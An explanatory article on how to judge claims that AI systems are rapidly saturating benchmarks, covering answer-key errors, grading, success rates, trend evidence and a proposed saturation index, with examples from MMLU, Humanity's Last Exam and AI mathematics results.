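# How to Evaluate Claims That AI Systems Are Rapidly Saturating Benchmarks

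## What the claim says and how benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks (questions, problems or jobs) with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Since about 2018, researchers have repeatedly published benchmarks that the best systems mostly failed at first, but within a few years the best systems scored near the top. A benchmark is called saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that people can no longer use the test to tell them apart. Many people draw the broader conclusion that AI capability is growing fast and will continue to do so.

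Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, makes a strong version of the claim, that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. In November, METR, a research group that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which says that the capabilities that matter for AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. METR's two claims are in some tension, because showing that capabilities are rising quickly requires a way to measure them.

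### From a question to a score

Suppose a railway company wants to know whether AI models can plan journeys. Its staff write 200 tasks, each with a page of timetable and a request for the latest train that reaches a certain town by a certain hour. Each task has one right answer, a clock time, which the staff record in an answer key. A short program sends the tasks to a model, finds the time in each reply and compares it with the key. The score is the share of replies that match. The company tests several frontier models, the most capable ones available at that date, and publishes their scores in a table.

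In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they pick any tasks. The network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. If the railway staff had done this, they might have noticed that their tasks test timetable reading, while "planning journeys" also includes dealing with cancelled trains and travellers who change their minds.

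A model's score depends partly on the harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or text. Suppose a model gets 124 of 200 tasks right (62%) when it must answer at once, but 150 (75%) when it has a calculator and can work at length. Both scores are correct. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A low score may come from a weak model or from weak elicitation.

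To judge whether 75% is a good score, the company gives the same tasks to thirty booking clerks, who average 88%. That figure is the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. It depends heavily on who is tested, and thirty passengers might have averaged 50%.

Some weeks later, a clerk discovers that six answers in the key are wrong. A model that solves every task will be marked wrong on those six and score 97%, so 97% is the ceiling, the highest score a system can reach by solving the tasks correctly. Grading mistakes lower the ceiling further, for instance if the program expects "08:45" and rejects "a quarter to nine". A model that scores 95% is therefore closer to the ceiling than it looks. A score of 100% should worry the company, because the model has matched six wrong answers, and the most likely explanation is that it had seen the key.

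Real benchmarks work in much the same way, but their grading varies more. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes an index that combines nine of them. One has 3,000 open questions. Another has 66 command-line tasks, which software marks as passed or failed. A third has 100 tasks about long PDF documents, and another language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, giving credit only if it meets them all. The firm runs each of these 100 tasks five times because a model's answers vary between attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking machine graders against human ones on a sample. It also warns that automatic grading draws testers towards abilities that are easy for a machine to score, which may not be the ones they care about.

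### How a benchmark ages

Benchmarks tend to follow a similar pattern, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee outlines in an article about the difficulty of measuring AI. At launch, most tasks are too hard for any model, and scores are near the bottom. Scores then rise steeply, with each new model gaining many points. Near the ceiling, the gains shrink and the leading models have similar scores. Researchers then release a harder test, on which scores start low again.

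The standard example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. By then, top models had already reached the human level on two earlier collections of language tests. They passed it on GLUE within a year of that benchmark's release in 2018, and roughly matched it on the harder SuperGLUE about a year after SuperGLUE appeared. For MMLU, students gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination. The harness showed the model up to five solved examples followed by the question, and counted the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%.

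On MMLU, people without special training, hired through an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using 95th-percentile scores from the original exams where available and educated guesses elsewhere. Later claims that models have reached "human level" on MMLU rely on this estimate.

The first models scored far below it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, starts with OpenAI's GPT-3 at 43.9%, but the best result in the original paper was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question sets. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 67.6% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. Lee gives the later scores as 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. So the best score rose by some 37 points in about two and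 a half years and then by less than four in the next two. Roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee puts the ceiling near 93%.

Stanford HAI still calls MMLU a widely cited measure of broad knowledge, but the developers of the strongest models have largely stopped reporting scores on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with no published MMLU score, while Indian models get some of their best results on the test. According to the study, a missing score does not prove saturation, because a developer may leave a test out to save money or to present a model in a better light. For MMLU, however, saturation is the obvious explanation because scores are crowded together. The test can no longer rank the best models, though it can still separate weaker ones.

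MMLU's successors have also become less useful for telling leading models apart. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, offers ten options per question instead of four, and at first it separated models much better. Stanford HAI notes that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, the fifteen leading models all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, within little more than four points of one another.

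Humanity's Last Exam was a more ambitious replacement, a set of questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for building it. Lee reports that the top score was 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026. Artificial Analysis now classes both MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations, and uses a 1,000-question version of the exam in its index.

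### Six premises

The argument from saturation to fast and lasting progress sounds like a single step. It needs six premises:

1. The scores are real: they come from an ability to do the tasks, and not from sight of the answers or a flattering test set-up.
2. The tests are near their ceiling.
3. The rise is fast on a meaningful scale.
4. The tasks are numerous and fairly chosen.
5. Success on them carries over to other work.
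6. The trend will last.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so evidence for one doesn't settle the rest, though people often present it as if it did.

The best model scored 12% in November 2026 on Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026), a benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance. Even if that score is accurate, it is far below the maximum and does not show saturation. It does not show slow progress either. A benchmark with most of its range unused is better for measuring the speed of progress than one on which scores are already near the top.

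Suppose that models are close to the ceiling of the railway test, and that its 200 tasks are all about equally hard. A slight improvement in reading timetables could have turned almost all of them from failures into successes, raising the score from 20% to 90% with a single new model. Underestimating progress is as easy as overestimating it. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4 on MMLU by 3.8 points, but a gain that small could reflect a large improvement in ability when scores are so near the ceiling.

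A rapid rise on a meaningful scale may still be measured with too few tasks. METR measures a model's ability by how long a human programmer needs for the tasks the model can complete. According to Lee, that time grew rapidly, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about fourteen and a half hours, but METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change it to eight or twenty.

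More and better tasks would fix that, but they would not guarantee that success on the benchmark carries over to real use. Suppose the railway company draws 2,000 tasks at random from the whole national timetable, so that their number and selection are beyond complaint, and a model scores 95%. The model could still do worse at the enquiry desk, where trains run late and travellers misremember the names of towns. Lee makes the general point about office work, where tasks are connected to other tasks and involve other people, and where it is sometimes unclear what needs doing at all.

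Even on easy questions, a high score can mislead about how well a model will work in practice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt. The researchers picked prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the set is not a fair sample of easy work. The gap still matters for any job that repeats the same step many times.

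Last, a skill can carry over and then stop improving. If every gain on the railway test came from letting models work ten times longer on each task, progress would end when the company stopped paying for longer runs. Lee calculates that if METR's task lengths keep doubling every six or seven months, models should manage week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. That forecast fails if the trend slows, but forecasts can also be too low. Forecasters had expected 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported a higher score more than a year earlier.

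Some premises matter more than others. If scores are far from the tests' ceiling, "saturating" is the wrong word, but capability may still be growing fast. If the scores are not real, they cannot support any of the later premises.

### What depends on the claim

Benchmark scores increasingly shape investment, policy and decisions about releasing models, according to Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language-model benchmarks. Forecasters also extrapolate from results such as METR's task lengths. Markets react to the performance behind the scores. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, large American technology stocks temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI. Investors were alarmed that R1 did so well against much costlier systems, so cost mattered as much as the scores.

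Law and safety policy also use benchmarks. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which determines when a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, lists benchmarks as one way to judge a model's capabilities. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires evidence that evaluation results are reproducible and hold outside the test. In slides on the saturation study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation can become outdated faster than officials can update them, and that high scores on a flawed test create false confidence that a question about capability is settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the American standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible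 evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

People who accept the same scores still disagree about what saturation means. Some think it shows real and fast progress. In their view, models have learned to do the tested tasks, and researchers cannot write hard tests quickly enough. Stanford HAI's finding that scores rose in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics within the same year supports this view. Others think saturation mainly shows optimisation for tests. They argue that developers know which benchmarks the public watches, that the questions circulate online, and that years of tuning against a fixed target raise scores more than ability.

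Akhtar and colleagues allow for both readings. They write that when a test is valid, scores crowded near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. They also found more saturation among older benchmarks, which is consistent with repeated optimisation, but the trend was modest and their data cannot establish the cause. New tasks can help tell the two apart. If the railway company wrote 200 new timetable tasks of the same difficulty and kept them private, a model that had learned to read timetables would score about as well as before, while one that had only adapted to the old questions would do worse.

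## How a trend differs from an anecdote

Much of the evidence for fast AI progress comes not from benchmarks but from reports of single successes, such as a model settling a famous conjecture or noticing something odd in the DNA of a virus. Such a report can be true and important and still reveal little about how fast AI is improving.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a traveller writes online that a model planned a perfect journey over four railway lines. This is an anecdote, a report of a success that readers cannot check. The traveller may have overlooked a missed connection, helped the model, or posted only after six failed attempts. An anecdote is therefore little more than a reason to test an ability.

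An anecdote about an AI system's success becomes an existence proof when it includes enough detail for other people to check the result. The clearest examples come from mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by the company's Claude Fable model. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns when a system of polynomials has an inverse that also consists of polynomials. A counterexample is hard to find but can be checked with some algebra, and Fortune (2026) reports that verification was complete by the next morning.

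Long proofs are harder to check, so mathematicians increasingly write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, many of them with Lean proofs. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs.

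A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, provided the Lean statement matches what mathematicians had in mind, and that whoever or whatever produced the proof could do so at least once. It does not show how often the model succeeds, how much the failed attempts cost, or how fast the model's ability is rising. It also does not show who did the work, because the file would pass the same check if a mathematician had supplied the main idea.

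A success rate is the number of successes divided by a known number of attempts, such as the railway company's 150 correct answers out of 200. From that rate, the company can predict that the model should get about three in four similar tasks right with the same harness. A trend consists of success rates on comparable tasks at several dates. If the best models of January, June and December score 45%, 62% and 75% on the railway test under the same conditions, the company can calculate how fast performance rose on that test, which the December score alone would not show.

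### The missing denominator

Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems that people give it. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, and the expected number of successes is ten. If a company published those ten without mentioning the other 990 attempts, its announcement would look the same as one for a model that solved ten problems out of ten.

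How much a success reveals about a model depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 50% success rate is fifty times as likely to succeed on a single attempt as one with a 1% rate. If each model gets 1,000 attempts, both are almost certain to succeed at least once, so people who hear only that one attempt worked can't use that to tell the models apart.

A success rate of 1% is realistic. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao put the success rate of AI tools on individual problems at about 1–2%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* (2026). The total number of solved problems was still impressive because people could run the tools on so many. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that in August OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results". Those ten could have come from twenty attempts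 or from a thousand.

The October release is more informative because the number of problems attempted is public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so 372 results make a rate of about 9%. But OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42% of the 372, or about 4% of all the problems posed, though this measure is probably too strict, since a proof can be correct before anyone has translated it into Lean. Even 4% is very high for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

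Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. A rate depends on the problems as much as on the model, so the two figures don't show a decline in the model's ability. We would expect a drop like this one, from 45% to 9%, if the second list was longer and harder.

The cost of a result should also include the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI paid for nearly eleven attempts per result, and each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 in total.

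### One striking failure

The same reasoning applies to failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. A hundred failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%, which would produce 120 solutions on 4,000 problems. To show that a model lacks an ability, a sceptic needs many attempts made with reasonable effort.

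A few years ago people mocked the best models because they could not reliably multiply numbers, as djbinder recalls in the LessWrong essay *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The failure was real, but it was evidence about one skill in the models of one period, and anyone who concluded from it that such systems would never do serious mathematics was wrong. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

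Expert verdicts go out of date in the same way. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Live Science in 2025 that no AI system had ever told mathematicians anything interesting that they did not already know. After the Jacobian counterexample a year later, he told Fortune, "It is a big day." His first remark may have been fair at the time, and it became misleading only if people kept quoting it as a limit on what AI could do.

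A failure may also come from missing tools. Laura Luebbert and colleagues asked AI agents, models that carry out a job over many steps, to fetch genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were too unreliable for building datasets. When the team gave the agents a program built to fetch these records, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

### Counting solved problems

djbinder's essay replaces stories about AI and mathematics with a count. Simply adding up solved problems would not work, because anyone can invent open problems without limit. Tao (2026) gives the example of working out the 10^10^10th digit of pi, a question that nobody has answered and that would teach mathematicians nothing. djbinder therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and looked at what had happened to the top 100.

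Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 problems on the list in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. This is stronger evidence than a collection of successes because the list also includes the problems that remain open.

The 32% figure is the share of problems solved, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so a problem solved on the first attempt counts the same as one that took a thousand. The rise therefore reflects both better models and greater effort. If AI companies used far more computing power on famous problems in 2026 than in 2025, some of the rise comes from that increase.

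The ranking could also bias the result. Papers mention a conjecture often if it is old, has a name and belongs to a large field, so the top 100 is a poor sample of mathematics as a whole. Such problems come with decades of partial results, which a model can draw on, but experts have also failed to solve them for the longest time. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Timing matters more for the comparison with earlier years. A newly solved problem gets a burst of attention, so counting mentions made after the solution would push solved problems up the list. Researchers also stop describing a conjecture as open once someone has settled it, so a ranking that relied on recent papers could miss problems that were prominent in the 1990s and were solved then, which would make the older totals too low. A single proof can also settle two related entries at once, which complicates the count.

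A different ranking would produce a different number. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. Leech and colleagues count 90 of those 500 problems, or 18%, in OpenAI's October release. The two shares cover different periods and different sets of results, so they can't be used to check each other. Still, biases in the ranking are unlikely to explain all of djbinder's jump, because the 32 solutions in half a year are eight times the earlier record for a full year.

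The count also helps with a dispute about what kind of mathematics AI can do. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) divides the AI results known by August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. News that summer made counterexamples look like a large category. Besides the Jacobian conjecture, The Algorithmic Bridge lists two other old conjectures that researchers announced were false within eight days in July.

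Among the 300 most-discussed problems, though, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure for the October release, 78 of 372 (21%). So AI does not seem to depend on counterexamples more than people do. These counts do not test the other half of the argument, since a general proof may still combine known techniques in a new way.

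### The disputed enzyme discovery

A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 comes with no such count, and people disagree even about the single success. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The agents started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), selected 3,500 systems for a closer look, and wrote reports on 20. One system, from viruses that infect bacteria, combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system from which biologists developed a gene-editing tool.

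Other scientists can check that the pattern exists. In laboratory tests, the repeats produced separate short RNA molecules during infection, so they probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. Some biologists therefore object to the word "discovery". Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) cites one who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

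Two other doubts are harder to resolve. One is whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says unpublished work there had already described "essentially the same finding". Mestre had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. If they had reached the model's training data, the case would resemble contamination, in which a model sees a test's tasks before taking it. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times story republished by The Irish Times, 2026). Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, and outsiders cannot compare the findings until the Copenhagen work is public.

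Mestre also thinks people probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' part as "only high-level direction". In the company's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern itself. But the researchers chose to search among reverse transcriptases, which in bacteria often sit beside partner proteins and RNA genes. That choice narrowed the search a great deal.

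Even if Anthropic is right on every point, this is one success at one date. To calculate a success rate, a reader would need to know how many of the 20 reports hold up and how many similar searches the company ran.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14 of them. In tests by two outside firms, between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with the field's usual 10–15%. The share of designs that worked is more useful than the share of targets, because success per target depends on how many designs each target gets. With ten independent designs, a 22% success rate gives a 92% chance that at least one works, and even a 12% rate gives a 72% chance.

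### What a trend claim needs

A claim that AI ability is rising fast needs at least a task list fixed independently of the results, a known number of attempts, a constant protocol, results from several dates, and stated uncertainty.

Koucký and Rozhoň, in *TCS500 benchmark*, come close to meeting the first requirement. They collected problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, and they record the earliest public date they can find for each solution. But the list includes problems solved since January, so they could have known some of the results when they chose the problems. A list fixed and published in advance would avoid this, but it could still hide progress, because easier problems tend to be solved first and the rate of new solutions can drop even as models improve.

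A trend must be based on when problems were solved, not when they were recorded as solved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 entries on a website that tracks the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some changed only because someone had rediscovered or verified a solution from years before. Using those entries as a baseline for AI would overestimate how fast people had been solving problems, and so underestimate how much AI had sped up the work.

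A constant protocol uses the same harness, number of attempts and definition of success at each date. If the railway company had made its model answer immediately in January but allowed it a calculator and more time in June, it would have reported a 13-point rise even though the model had not changed. If the aim is to measure what models can do with the best tools available at the time, the tools should change, but the claim is then about the whole system and should include its cost.

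Scores from two dates can show a change, but a third is needed to tell a steady rise from a single jump. Each score is also uncertain. For a score of 75% on 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 69% to 81%. A later rise to 80% could therefore be due to chance.

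## When a benchmark counts as saturated

The argument from saturation also works only if models are close to the ceiling on the tests it cites. People call a test "saturated" in at least three situations: when models reach human level, when a model reaches the maximum score, and when the top models score so alike that the test can no longer rank them.

All three conditions hold for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 65% for experts with doctorates. Another testing firm, Vals AI, ranked the three leading models within 0.75 points of one another in its *GPQA Diamond* in September 2026, a difference of one or two questions. The firm has stopped running the test on new models. On many other tests, only one of the conditions holds.

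### Human level, maximum score and crowded leaders

When MMLU came out in 2020, UnifiedQA and GPT-3 both beat the untrained people hired online to take it, so by that standard models had already reached human level. But both models scored below 50%, and because the test had thousands of questions, the five-point gap between them was easily large enough to rank them.

A model can also reach the maximum achievable score while appearing to trail people. Suppose the railway test has a faultless answer key, but its grading program rejects correct answers on 30 of the 200 tasks because of their format. A model that solves every task scores 85%, the highest possible score. If staff mark the booking clerks' answers by hand, the clerks still score 88% and appear to be ahead. If the next-best model scores 60%, the test still separates models very well.

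Finally, suppose the five best models all score between 60% and 61% on the railway test. They score below the clerks and far below the ceiling, yet the company can't tell which model is best.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the test's ceiling. Their definition leaves out human performance because many benchmarks have no human baseline, or a badly measured one, and because a test can still rank models that outperform people.

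### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top models' scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling. Their clearest case is LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly to keep them out of training data. The five best models scored within 1.1 points of one another, at around 79%. The models may have shared a weakness, or the test may have been too noisy to detect real differences between them.

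A stagnant benchmark can become useful again. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which scores plateaued until developers changed how they built models.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues separated three reasons why the record on a benchmark stops rising: the technology stalls, researchers lose interest in the test, or scores reach the ceiling. They took results up to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public archive. For 654 of these, they had enough record-setting results to sort the curves by shape. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat for a while before rising sharply.

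So more than a fifth of the curves would have misled anyone who took the plateau for a limit. These shares are rough, because the archive held only about a third of published record results, by the team's own estimate. A curve's shape also doesn't show how far it is from the test's ceiling, so a flattened curve could have stopped at 99% or at 60%.

### The saturation index

Ott and colleagues had no numerical rule for deciding when a benchmark is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues propose one, an index between 0 and 1, which takes four steps to calculate:

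1. Take the five best scores on the benchmark's leaderboard, from s1 (the highest) to s5.
2. Estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the first and the fifth: SE_Δ = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / n_eff], where n_eff = n^α and n is the number of tasks.
3. Divide the gap by that uncertainty: R = (s1 − s5) / SE_Δ.
4. Convert the result into the index: S = exp(−R²).

If the five models have identical scores, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation as very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, and low or very low below 0.3.

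When the exponent α is 1, n_eff equals the number of tasks and step 2 is the standard textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues make the unusual choice of α = 0.5, which replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so a test with 400 tasks counts as if it had only 20.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-task test and the fifth-best scores 92%. With α = 0.5, SE_Δ is √(0.1211 / 20), or about 0.078. R is 0.03 / 0.078, or about 0.39, and S is about 0.86, which is high saturation. With α = 1, SE_Δ falls to about 0.017, R rises to about 1.72, and S falls to about 0.05, which is low saturation.

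The same thing happens with real benchmarks. In the table, the values for α = 0.5 come from Akhtar and colleagues, except in the worked example. The last column applies their formula with α = 1. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks, and TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
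|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Worked example | 400 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results across their whole sample. The benchmarks were in nearly the same order with α = 0.5 as with α = 1 (the rankings had a correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18%) kept the same label. Even using the top three models instead of the top five changed the label of about half.

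The index uses α = 0.5 because test sizes in the sample range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest tests would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. This choice has some merit, since the textbook formula covers only the chance variation from which tasks are in the test, and leaderboard scores also vary for other reasons. But no statistical argument leads to 0.5 in particular. The index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks but poor for counting how many are saturated.

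The labels can also mislead about whether a test still ranks models. At the usual 95% level, a gap is statistically detectable only when R is above 1.96, which means an index below about 0.02. In the worked example with α = 1, R is 1.72. The label is "low", yet the company couldn't say with 95% confidence that the first model is better than the fifth.

More fundamentally, the formula doesn't measure how far scores are from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score in place of the ceiling, so the best model always appears to have reached it. That is why LiveBench, their example of stagnation, has a higher index than MATH-500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

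GPQA Diamond shows how a saturation index can mislead. In the paper's data, the benchmark's top five scores ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which for a 198-question test gives an index of about 0.88, well into the "high" range. The best score has since risen by more than eight points, so the test was not yet saturated.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks in total. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Because the study focuses on widely used benchmarks, its results may not apply to obscure ones.

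Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The 29 include stagnant benchmarks such as LiveBench, so the count doesn't show that models have reached the ceiling on nearly half of all tests. The count also depends on α. Raising α to 1 lowers every benchmark's index, so it could only reduce the count, while lowering α to 0 could only increase it.

Leading models were somewhat harder to tell apart on older benchmarks. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend isn't statistically significant, because each group contains so few benchmarks. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that included many properties together. The 43% figure is arguably more striking than the trend, because it means that leading models are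 often hard to tell apart within two years of a benchmark's release.

Size was the other consistent predictor, with a lower index for benchmarks with more tasks. This is partly a result of the formula, because n appears in step 2. If the test in the worked example had 10,000 tasks instead of 400, the same two scores would give an index of about 0.48 instead of 0.86. Larger tests do separate models better, but the study can't show how much of the association has a cause other than the formula.

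Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as crowded as multiple-choice ones, in a fairly balanced comparison of 31 benchmarks against 28. Multilingual tests looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts, however, held up better than others of a similar age.

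Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, and in their slides they call the protective effect of private tests a myth. The evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from about 7% to 93%, which would fit either a large protective effect or a harmful one. Privacy is also meant to keep answers out of training data. A private test will still saturate if models learn to do its tasks, but its scores will be easier to trust.

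### Wrong answer keys and the real ceiling

Judging how close models are to the ceiling requires an estimate of how many tasks have wrong answer keys or faulty grading. These faults lower the ceiling and also shrink the differences between models. If 10% of the tasks are faulty, a real gap of ten points between two models shows up as nine.

The best-known audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They found that more than 9% were faulty. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, the team estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole test, which fits Lee's ceiling of about 93%.

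The errors were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, 33 of them because the answer key was wrong. Ten leading models scored between 86% and 93% on the sound virology questions but only between 55% and 60% on all 100, so the faulty questions made progress appear to have stalled at a mediocre level.

Gema and colleagues also emphasise that the rankings changed, with one Llama model moving from 16th place in virology to joint first. This is weaker evidence of a problem because only 43 virology questions were sound, which makes the difference between 93% and 91% a single answer.

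Humanity's Last Exam is more vulnerable to wrong answer keys because of how its makers selected questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains that they rejected questions that leading models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and human reviewers chose the final set from these. A question with a wrong answer key passes the first filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

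Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and that models solve 80% of the rest. The filter keeps 190 correctly keyed questions and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Human review should catch some errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

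FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, as quoted in the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. According to an update to the post, Scale AI, which helped create the exam, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

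A team at Alibaba tried to repair the whole exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed without changes. The team revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Not all of the 73% that failed to pass unchanged had wrong answers, because some revisions only fixed a flaw in the written explanation, which has no effect on scores.

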